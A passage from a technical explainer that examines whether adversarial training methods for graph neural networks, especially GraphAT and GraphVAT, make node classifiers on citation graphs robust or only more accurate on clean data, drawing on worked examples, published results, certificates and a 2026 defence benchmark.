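In the second case, an attacker could still push all 99 neighbours in the same direction. GraphAT therefore trains on perturbations from neighbours, but it doesn't choose them for the harm they do to the receiving node.

### Two linked nodes

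The smallest possible graph shows what a comparison between neighbours can miss. If two nodes have a link to each other and no others, each has two connections including its self-connection, so

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each node receives the average of both nodes' features, so both always get the same prediction.

Suppose the right class leads by 1.5 points at node 1 and by 0.5 at node 2, judging each paper by its own words. The average lead is 1, which gives both papers a probability of 0.73 for the right class. An attacker then changes node 2 so that the right class trails by 3.5 points. The average lead falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The GCN now misclassifies node 1 because of its neighbour, as Feng and colleagues feared.

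The penalty registers this only if the neighbour's prediction comes from the clean graph.

| Source of the neighbour's prediction | Penalty before the attack | Penalty after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed forward pass | 0 | 0 |
| Clean forward pass | 0 | 0.46 |

If both predictions come from the perturbed pass, the two papers can move together into the wrong class without any penalty. Feng and colleagues' formula avoids this by giving the model the graph $G$ as a second input. They define $G$ to include the unperturbed features of all nodes, so the neighbour's prediction is clean.

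But in this graph the node and its neighbour have the same clean prediction, so the penalty becomes the divergence between the node's predictions with and without the perturbation. This is VAT's penalty with its two arguments swapped, which makes almost no difference for small perturbations. The penalty does protect the pair, but using the neighbour's prediction adds nothing beyond what VAT provides.

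Unlike VAT, though, GraphAT doesn't hold the clean prediction fixed, so a training step may also move it towards the perturbed one.

GraphAT's one-step approximation doesn't provide even the protection that the formula gives. Because the two predictions are identical, the gradient is zero, so the rule $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$ divides zero by zero. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common safeguard, would give $r = 0$ and no penalty. VAT's random offset avoids this problem.

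The same failure occurs in larger graphs. If two linked nodes have the same other neighbours, their rows of $S$ are identical, and they get the same prediction whatever words they contain. The nine papers that all cite one another are an example.

Exact agreement is a special case. When two predictions differ even slightly, GraphAT scales the gradient to length $\epsilon$, however small it is. In the simplified GCN with two classes, feature changes along a single line shift the balance between the classes most for their size, so GraphAT and VAT both perturb along that line. With seven classes, the small difference between the two predictions determines GraphAT's direction, and the node may be more sensitive to changes in another direction.

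A coordinated attack is harder to find with GraphAT. On a ring, where every node has two links, Mafi and colleagues' best attack applies the same change to every node. In the simplified GCN, this shifts all scores equally and doesn't change the differences between neighbours' scores. The attack therefore adds little to the disagreement between neighbours that GraphAT searches for, even if it makes every prediction wrong.

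### The missing comparison

GraphAT's penalty combines plain smoothing with an adversarial perturbation. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ would leave only the smoothing, so comparing GraphAT with the same GCN trained this way would show what the perturbation adds. Feng and colleagues compare GraphAT with an ordinary GCN, VAT and GraphVAT, but not with this smoothing-only version.

The closest later experiments add other unperturbed penalties to a GCN. Stretcu, Viswanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Agreement Models for Semi-Supervised Learning*, used the penalty from Neural Graph Machines (NGM), an earlier method that penalises the distance between the hidden representations of linked nodes. Yang, Ma and Cheng (2020), in *Rethinking Graph Regularization for Graph Neural Networks*, tested the graph Laplacian penalty and their own penalty, P-reg, which compares each node's output with the average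 output of its neighbours. The table shows how many percentage points each penalty added to a GCN's clean accuracy.

| Penalty | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGM, 128 hidden units | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| NGM, 1,024 hidden units | +0.7 | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Laplacian, random splits | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| P-reg | +1.7 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| GraphAT, run by Yang and colleagues | +0.8 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
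| GraphAT, run by Feng and colleagues | +1.1 | +4.1 | not tested |

GraphAT's gain over an ordinary GCN on Citeseer is less than half as large in Yang and colleagues' runs. GraphAT did equally well there, at 73.5%, but the GCN reached 71.6% instead of 69.3%.

The penalties that compare linked nodes pair by pair added almost nothing on Citeseer, so they don't explain GraphAT's gain. P-reg does better than GraphAT on all three graphs without perturbing anything, although its lead on Cora is about as large as the variation between runs. Gains of this size on clean data therefore don't require adversarial perturbations.

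However, P-reg differs from GraphAT at $\epsilon = 0$. Suppose a node has a score of 0 and its two neighbours have scores of 1 and −1. The Laplacian penalty is 1 for each edge, but the P-reg penalty for this node is 0 because the neighbours' average is also 0. P-reg therefore does not penalise a paper for sitting between two subfields, at least in that paper's own term. GraphAT samples neighbours and, like the Laplacian penalty, compares the node with each one separately.

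Yang and colleagues also used cross-entropy as P-reg's measure of difference in these experiments. Cross-entropy equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the node's own prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Two nodes that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have a divergence of zero but a cross-entropy of 0.69. If both predict (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is still zero but the cross-entropy is only 0.33. Part of P-reg's gain may therefore come from encouraging confident predictions.

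Yang and colleagues argue that the Laplacian penalty fails because a GCN layer is itself a simple function of the graph Laplacian, so the model already contains the information that the penalty would supply. Their results with an ordinary network, which ignores the citations, support this, since the penalty raised its accuracy on Cora from 57.5% to 60.3%. In Stretcu and colleagues' tests, NGM's penalty raised such a network's accuracy much more, from 51.7% to 77.7%.

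These experiments all measured clean accuracy, so they don't show whether smoothing alone would also reproduce GraphAT's robustness. To test this, one could train four GCNs without dropout: one with no penalty, one with VAT, one with GraphAT and one with GraphAT at $\epsilon = 0$. Each target node would then be attacked once through its own features and once through its neighbours' features alone. If GraphAT did no better than VAT against the attack through neighbours, its comparison between nodes would not help against the kind of perturbation that motivated it.

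### Whether neighbours should agree

A penalty that blocked perturbations from neighbours would still do harm if it also removed real differences between nodes. Kipf and Welling warned that assuming connected nodes share a label might restrict what a model can learn. *Graph-based semi-supervised learning for relational networks* (2016) traces this assumption to early methods, which mostly worked on independent data points and built the graph by linking similar ones. It was reasonable to expect those linked points to share a label, but citations, friendships and purchases connect nodes for reasons other than similarity.

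Homophily also has limits within the citation graphs. Stretcu and colleagues started from the labelled papers and followed only citations between papers of the same class. They reached 84% of the papers in Cora and 85% in Pubmed, but only 49% in Citeseer. A neighbour penalty can therefore connect the other 51% of Citeseer's papers to a label only through at least one edge that joins different classes.

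A strong penalty harms predictions even where most edges are reliable. Yang and colleagues prove that minimising P-reg alone gives every node the same output, just as infinitely many rounds of graph convolution would. In a connected graph, the Laplacian penalty is likewise zero only when all nodes have the same prediction. In their experiments on Cora, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased P-reg's weight. At the best weight, 0.7, the tightness of the output clusters for each class was roughly between that of a two-layer GCN and that of a three-layer GCN.

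On that evidence, a moderate neighbour penalty acts like a little extra smoothing, which is an odd defence if smoothing spreads perturbations. However, the penalty does not let an attacker affect more distant nodes, because the trained network still has two layers and the same receptive field.

Stretcu and colleagues measured the damage from false agreement by adding edges between Citeseer papers of different classes. They trained an ordinary network, which uses the graph only through the penalty, so message passing could not have caused the damage. On the original graph, NGM's penalty raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.8%, but the benefit shrank with each batch of added edges. Once 60% or fewer of the edges joined papers of the same class, the network did better without the penalty.

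The added edges were random, whereas real edges between different classes often follow a pattern. In a dating network where most people seek the opposite sex, for example, knowing a neighbour's class helps greatly in predicting a person's own. Instead of assuming that neighbours agree, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Heterophily* (Gatterbauer, 2014) uses a table of how compatible each pair of classes is, which its method can estimate from a partly labelled graph. Suppose neighbours belong to opposite classes 90% of the time. A neighbour's prediction of (0.8, 0.2) then suggests (0.26, 0.74) for the node, but GraphAT would penalise that prediction because it differs from the neighbour's.

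In Stretcu and colleagues' method, a second network, the agreement model, estimates from two nodes' features how likely they are to share a class, and this estimate weights the penalty on their edge. Training alternates between the two networks. After each round, the method adds up to 200 of the classifier's most confident predictions to the labelled data, which gives the agreement model more pairs to learn from. On the altered Citeseer graph, an ordinary network trained this way still reached 70% accuracy when only 5% of the edges joined papers of the same class.

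With a GCN, they report 86.2% on Cora and 86.0% on Pubmed, far above the other methods here. Yang and colleagues ran the published code and got 82.3% and 79.6%. Some of the improvement may also come from the added labels rather than the selective penalty.

*AdvSynGNN*, the 2026 design that uses adversarial regularisation to reduce dependence on homophily, also learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its attention score for a pair of nodes includes a learned function of both nodes' features, so a dissimilar neighbour can receive little weight, or much weight if it is informative. But a later step still assumes that neighbours agree, because it averages predictions along the edges of a graph in which a generator network has weakened some links and added others. A separate correction step uses a learned confidence for each node, but a single number per node cannot distinguish a helpful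 neighbour from a misleading one.

A baseline in the PerturbEmbedding experiments lost accuracy on graphs with weak homophily. If that baseline was GraphAT, the loss may have come from its assumption that neighbours agree.

### A small penalty weight

In GraphAT's defence, its penalty is only one part of the loss. If $\beta$ is small, the labelled data can outweigh the pull towards a neighbour of another class and preserve real differences between the two nodes.

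For labelled nodes this is correct, but the margin depends heavily on $\beta$. The results below are for a labelled node with one neighbour from the other class, where the neighbour's prediction stays at (0.1, 0.9). They come from minimising the cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the divergence, without a perturbation, assuming the model can set the node's prediction freely.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the node's correct class |
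|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 |

The pull in this example is harmless at $\beta = 0.1$, near the best value in Feng and colleagues' tests. At 1.0, their published setting for Cora, the model would misclassify a labelled training node. A real GCN shares its weights among all nodes, so it cannot adjust one prediction in isolation. The numbers would also differ if the loss averaged over nodes instead of summing.

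The reply is weaker for unlabelled nodes, which make up 95% of Cora and include the whole test set, because they have no cross-entropy term to oppose the penalty. If training could set an unlabelled node's prediction freely, minimising the loss would make it match the neighbour's exactly, however small $\beta$ was. Only the shared weights prevent this, because they must also classify labelled papers with similar words.

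Real differences between neighbours also account for most of the penalty. Predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a divergence of 1.76, compared with 0.026 for (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). One edge between two confidently classified papers from different subfields therefore adds as much to the penalty as 68 edges with the smaller disagreement. Lowering $\beta$ reduces all these contributions by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change.

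According to Stretcu and colleagues, a large weight on a neighbour penalty lets misleading edges disrupt the model, while a small one fails to prevent overfitting. In GraphAT, lowering the weight $\beta$ to protect real differences also gives up some robustness, because $\beta$ multiplies the part of the penalty that reduces sensitivity to perturbations. GraphVAT could avoid this trade-off by combining a small $\beta$ with a larger weight $\alpha$ on each node's own change, but its published settings for Cora are the reverse, with $\beta = 1.0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

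## Do these methods make models robust or only more accurate?

Most of the published evidence for GraphAT and virtual adversarial training is accuracy on clean data. Two papers from 2019 report results on the same three graphs, and the table gives their test accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Paper | Cora | Citeseer | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | Feng and colleagues | 81.4 | 69.3 | 61.2 |
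| VAT | Feng and colleagues | 79.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT | Feng and colleagues | 82.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| GraphVAT | Feng and colleagues | 82.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary GCN | Deng and colleagues | 81.5 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Random perturbations | Deng and colleagues | 82.3 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| VAT | Deng and colleagues | 82.8 | 73.0 | 66.0 |
| S-BVAT | Deng and colleagues | 83.4 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| O-BVAT | Deng and colleagues | 83.6 | 74.0 | 67.1 |

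VAT lowers accuracy on Cora by 2.1 points in one paper and raises it by 1.3 in the other. The implementations differ in several ways that could explain this. For example, Deng and colleagues perturb a node's whole receptive field, and their loss also rewards confident predictions. Results for a method with the same name can differ by 3.5 points between papers, three times GraphAT's gain on Cora.

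An ordinary GCN has two reported accuracies on NELL, 61.2% and 66.0%. The higher is Kipf and Welling's original result, as listed by Deng and colleagues. GraphVAT reaches 64.7%, which is below that result. Its 3.5-point gain over the lower figure is smaller than the 4.8-point gap between the two GCN figures, so it is unclear whether GraphVAT improves on a good GCN on this dataset.

Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that GraphAT outperforms normal training by 4.51%, but that figure is the mean of GraphVAT's relative gains, which are 6.35% on Citeseer, 1.47% on Cora and 5.72% on NELL. GraphAT without GraphVAT's virtual adversarial term has relative gains of 5.9%, 1.4% and 1.8% on the same datasets, a mean of about 3.0%. The mean gain in percentage points is 2.1 for GraphAT and 3.0 for GraphVAT.

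### How much of the gain comes from the perturbations

Feng and colleagues attribute GraphVAT's whole advantage to adversarial training because, they say, nothing else distinguishes it from the GCN. But they also turned off dropout for the adversarial methods. They tried 90 combinations of settings for GraphAT, then another 90 for GraphVAT's extra settings, while keeping the hidden layer size and weight penalty at the values that suited the GCN. A search this wide can find a slightly better model by luck, especially with only 500 validation nodes.

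The paper on GraphAT and GraphVAT doesn't report how much accuracy varies between runs. For the adversarial methods of Deng and colleagues, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.5 to 0.8 points on Cora and 0.6 to 1.3 on Citeseer. If GraphAT varies about as much, its gain of 4.1 points on Citeseer is much larger than the variation between runs, but its gain of 1.1 points on Cora might be due to chance. GraphVAT's lead over GraphAT on Cora is 0.1 points, which is one more correctly classified paper out of 1,000.

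Random perturbations are a useful control because they add noise without searching for a harmful direction. On Cora they raised accuracy by 0.8 points, more than half of VAT's gain in the same paper. The remaining 0.5 points could be chance, since the runs with random perturbations had a standard deviation of 2.0. On Citeseer, VAT was 1.6 points better than random perturbations, which is harder to attribute to chance. On NELL, random perturbations, VAT and S-BVAT all only equalled the ordinary GCN, although Deng and colleagues write that all their adversarial methods beat it by a large margin on every graph.

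O-BVAT has the highest accuracy in the table on all three graphs, although it never compares a node with its neighbours. Clean accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the neighbour penalty. The implementations differ, so these results don't prove that O-BVAT is better than GraphVAT.

Methods without adversarial perturbations reach similar accuracy. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, scored 83.0% on Cora and 72.5% on Citeseer. GraphSGAN, which trains a second network to generate fake nodes, scored 83.0% and 73.1%. An improvement of this size could come from many kinds of regularisation or from a change of architecture, so it is almost no evidence of how a model performs under attack.

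### What the 2019 robustness tests leave open

Feng and colleagues tested robustness with the same one-step feature perturbation that GraphAT trains on, so GraphAT's advantage in that test is weak evidence that it would resist stronger or different attacks. Deng and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under attack.

Both papers also tested on nodes that were in the graph during training. Gosch and colleagues list both among the earlier work with this flaw. They proved that a transductive model can be perfectly robust by storing the clean graph, and asked whether real training methods benefit from something similar.

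### Pseudo-labels from the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues examined an earlier method that trains a GCN on adversarial edge changes. It also uses self-training, a common way to learn from unlabelled nodes. A first model $f'$ trains on the labelled nodes and predicts a class for every other node. A new model $f$ then trains on all the nodes, with these predictions as pseudo-labels. If $G$ is the clean graph and $\tilde{G}$ the attacked one, the combined loss is

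$$\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \ell\big(f(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{unlabelled}} \ell\big(f(\tilde{G})_i,\, f'(G)_i\big)$$

The second sum includes the test nodes, and its targets come from the clean graph. The model therefore learns which answer to give for each test node when an attacker has changed the edges. This leaks the clean predictions, though not the test labels, and a model only has to repeat its clean predictions under attack to be robust to evasion.

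To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, they trained a GCN on Cora with each, with both and with neither. Most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other datasets, architectures and attack strengths.

Gosch and colleagues trained a more flexible network on Cora with the same pseudo-labels, against an attacker who could make as many changes as the graph had edges. Its accuracy then stayed almost constant under severe attacks, because it relied entirely on the shortcut. It had learned to ignore the citations and match each paper's words to that paper's pseudo-label, which works only for papers it has already seen.

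GraphAT doesn't use pseudo-labels and wasn't retrained, so the size of the effect on its results is unknown. Ignoring citations wouldn't protect it, because it would still receive the perturbed words. But GraphAT has a comparable advantage with features, because it trains on perturbed versions of the test papers.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in an inductive setting. They removed 10% of the nodes as a test set, trained on a graph without these or the validation nodes, and put the test nodes back only for evaluation. Self-training is harmless here because the first model can't produce pseudo-labels for nodes it hasn't seen.

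Their best results come from networks with learnable diffusion. One of these, GPRGNN, first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features with an ordinary network and then mixes them as follows:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, S^k H\Big)$$

The coefficients $\gamma_k$ are trainable and determine how much the model relies on the node itself ($k = 0$), on one round of mixing ($k = 1$), and so on. Setting $\gamma_0$ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a network that does not use the graph.

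GPRGNN multiplies a pattern of frequency $\lambda$ by $\sum_k \gamma_k (1-\lambda)^k$. On the three-node path, whose frequencies are 0, 1/2 and 7/6, the coefficients $\gamma_0 = \gamma_1 = 0.5$ leave 100%, 75% and 42% of the three patterns. With $\gamma_0 = 1$ and $\gamma_1 = -0.5$, the proportions are 50%, 75% and 108%, so the model emphasises differences between neighbours. A GCN's filter is fixed, but adversarial training can adjust GPRGNN's coefficients to give the filter that is most robust to the attack.

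The table shows results on Citeseer for an attacker who changes edges after training, with a budget of 25% of the edges at the target nodes. The attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker optimises the changes against the model under test. In one version, the attacker also cannot change more than half of any node's edges. The adversarially trained models in the table were trained against this version. The last column is the share of nodes that a smoothed version of the model classifies correctly, with a guarantee that adding any three edges would not change the prediction.

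| Model | Clean | Attack with limit per node | Attack without limit per node | Certified, three added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% | 1.7% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% | 12.4% |
| Soft median with diffusion | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 62.0% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 69.1% |

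Adversarial training raised the GCN's accuracy under the limited attack by 10.9 points and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. It raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack by 19.3 points and lowered its clean accuracy by half a point. Both models therefore became more robust, which comparing clean accuracies would not have shown. The architecture also matters considerably, since the adversarially trained GCN was still less robust than the soft median, which has no adversarial training.

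The limit per node makes the attack more realistic, but also easier to resist. The limit is half of a node's edges, rounded down, so the attacker can't add or remove any edge at a paper with only one citation link. Citeseer has many such papers. Training GPRGNN against the attack without this limit also had a drawback, because the model learned a filter that emphasises differences between neighbours, with coefficients like those that suit a graph whose edges carry no information.

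On Cora, adversarial training with the per-node limit raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 70.0%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.4%. On Squirrel, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages with weak homophily, accuracy under attack rose from 28.4% to 33.8%, but the standard errors were 5.1 and 3.7 points. Clean accuracy there fell from 40.0% to 37.8%. So robustness and clean accuracy can move together, separately or in opposite directions.

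These results support adversarial training as an approach, but not GraphAT itself. The attacker changes edges, and the training minimises the loss on correct labels and pseudo-labels without comparing neighbours, as GraphAT would. The results therefore don't show how well GraphAT would withstand feature changes at unseen nodes.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Adaptive attacks matter because many defences block only the attacks their designers anticipated. For example, before training a GCN, Jaccard-GCN removes edges between papers that have few words in common. It measures the similarity of two papers as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

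Suppose each paper contains 20 words from the vocabulary and the defence removes every edge with a similarity below 0.05. If two papers share one word, their similarity is 1/39, or about 0.03, and the defence removes the edge. If they share three words, their similarity is 3/37, or about 0.08, and the edge stays. An attacker who plans against an ordinary GCN picks the most harmful papers regardless of their words, so the defence removes many of the added edges. An attacker who knows the rule picks the most harmful papers among those that share at least two words.

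Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, attacked seven popular defences in this way. Most were no more robust than an undefended network, or only marginally more robust, although the original papers had reported clear improvements. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training. Ngo and colleagues also leave it out, explaining that such methods need the clean graph during training, which a defender doesn't have after a poisoning attack.

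An adaptive attack on GraphAT would be easy to design. The method changes only how the weights are trained, so at test time the model is an ordinary two-layer GCN with no filter or other obstacle to the gradient. The attacker could run projected gradient descent on the trained model, perturbing all the features in the target's receptive field to maximise the lead of a wrong class over the right one.

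Feng and colleagues compute their test perturbations on the model under attack, which makes the test adaptive in one respect, but they don't choose the perturbations to cause misclassification.

### Certificates against changed words

Even if a strong attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) derives robustness certificates for changes to binary word features. The attacker may change a limited number of words at each node and a limited number in total. Each change adds or removes a whole word, unlike GraphAT's perturbations.

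Without ReLU, the calculation is exact and simple. In the three-node path with node 3 as the target, as before, a word whose weights favour the wrong class by 2 points shifts the target's balance by 0.83 if it is at node 3, 0.68 at node 2 and 0.33 at node 1. If no available word does more than this, and the attacker may change one word per node and two in total, the worst attack changes one word at node 3 and one at node 2, for a shift of 1.51. The prediction is therefore certified if the right class leads by 1.6, but the attack succeeds if it leads by 1.4.

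One can also certify the two routes separately. If the attacker can change only the neighbours, the worst shift is 0.68 + 0.33, or about 1.01. A lead of 1.4 is therefore safe against these attacks, although it isn't safe in general.

ReLU makes the exact worst case hard to compute, so the method calculates a bound on it. It first uses the budgets to find a range for the input of each hidden unit. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves linearly. If the range is, for example, −1 to 3, the method allows any output between the ReLU curve and the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. For an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the method allows any value from 1 to 1.5. Finding the smallest lead of the right class over this larger set of outputs is much easier, and the result is never larger than the true worst-case lead, though it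 may be smaller.

If the minimum is still positive, the prediction is safe. If it's negative, we may not know whether the prediction is safe, because the calculation could have used outputs that no real input produces.

Zügner and Günnemann also train on this limit. Their loss adds a penalty whenever the guaranteed lead $m_i$ of node $i$ falls short of a chosen margin $M$:

$$\max(0,\; M - m_i)$$

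For unlabelled nodes, the training uses the model's predicted class in place of the correct one. They report that this makes GCNs considerably more robust with little effect on accuracy. Like GraphAT's, this training uses every node in the graph, but it minimises an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack can do, whereas GraphAT minimises the damage from one approximate attack, which may do far less damage than the worst one.

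Feng and colleagues published no certificates for GraphAT, but because it produces an ordinary GCN, one could compute the same certificates for it and compare them with those of VAT and an untreated GCN. The models would need to train on plain 0 and 1 features. With the normalised features that Feng and colleagues used, adding one word changes the value of every other word in the paper, which the certification method doesn't allow for.

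A robustness certificate doesn't solve the transductive problem, because a model that used a stored copy of the graph would receive a perfect certificate for every perturbation budget.

### The 2026 benchmark

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of defences so far. It used 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were only for choosing good settings for each network. The other 98,960 measured the effect of seven attacks on four undefended types of network and nine defences, across six graphs. Most results are averages over five random splits, with three runs on each.

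The tuning was a response to the practice of attacking networks with fixed, arbitrary settings. For one attack on one type of network, the misclassification rate differed by about 15% on average between tuned and fixed settings, and the tuned networks were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer.

In each run, Ngo and colleagues attack 50 test nodes that the model classifies correctly. Ten have the most neighbours, ten have the fewest, ten have the most confident predictions, ten have the least confident ones, and ten are chosen at random. The usual selection method, which goes back to Zügner and colleagues' 2018 attack, uses confidence but not the number of neighbours.

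The choice of target nodes changes the conclusions. Under poisoning attacks, undefended networks misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, while nodes with few neighbours remained vulnerable. A study whose targets include few well-connected nodes will therefore make attacks look stronger and networks weaker than they are on average.

In the main experiments, the attacker plans the changes on a substitute network, without knowing which model or defence is in use. The table shows the share of targets, averaged over the seven attacks, that the model misclassified after the attacker changed one edge in the trained model's input graph.

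| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% |
| RGCN | 26.8% | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8% | 19.6% | 28.5% |
| GCORN | 22.3% | 19.5% | too slow to test |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| GRAND | 16.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

GNNGuard, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes or reduces their weight, was by far the most robust. The highest attack success rate on Cora was 8.4% against GNNGuard, compared with 32.1% against the GCN. These rates rose to 10.3% and 33.5% when the attacker changed the edge before training. RGCN, which uses variance-based attention, was hardly better than no defence.

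Jaccard-GCN and GARNET both try to repair the graph before a network uses it. Jaccard-GCN removes suspicious edges, while GARNET rebuilds the graph from its dominant patterns. Both helped, but much less than GNNGuard. GRAND is the method in the table most similar to virtual adversarial training, but it trains the model to give consistent predictions when nodes' features are dropped at random rather than perturbed adversarially.

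GNNGuard's lead calls for caution. On Chameleon, another Wikipedia graph with weak homophily, no attack succeeded against it, because it had removed every edge. A model without edges is trivially immune to edge attacks, as is a model that has memorised the graph. The benchmark's main measure doesn't reveal this, because it counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model with poor clean accuracy can still have a misclassification rate of zero.

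Ngo and colleagues also added a simple attack as a baseline. It picks edges at random among nodes chosen by their features and number of neighbours, without using gradients. Against defended networks on the three citation graphs, it was the most successful attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it won 26 of 30 comparisons. Where it beat the optimised attacks, they were probably aimed at the wrong model. The defences' scores may therefore partly reflect the attackers' lack of knowledge about the defended model.

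Ngo and colleagues left attacks tailored to each defence out of scope. They included an adaptive version of one general attack, which made only a marginal difference, but this is not a substitute for an attack that exploits a known pruning rule. They also didn't compute certificates, and they worked in the transductive setting.

GraphAT isn't among the nine defences. Ngo and colleagues cite it, along with the batch methods of Deng and colleagues, but exclude all robust training methods for the same reason as Mujkanovic and colleagues. That reason applies to poisoning. In the evasion half of the benchmark, every model trains on the clean graph, so GraphAT could have been tested there.

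The benchmark also doesn't test any defence against feature attacks, the kind GraphAT was built for. A smaller experiment uses these attacks, but only on undefended networks, where they succeeded against 94.9% of nodes with few neighbours and 11.9% of those with many. Nodes with few neighbours therefore most need a defence against feature changes, and GraphVAT improved clean accuracy most on these nodes, but whether it also makes them more robust remains untested.
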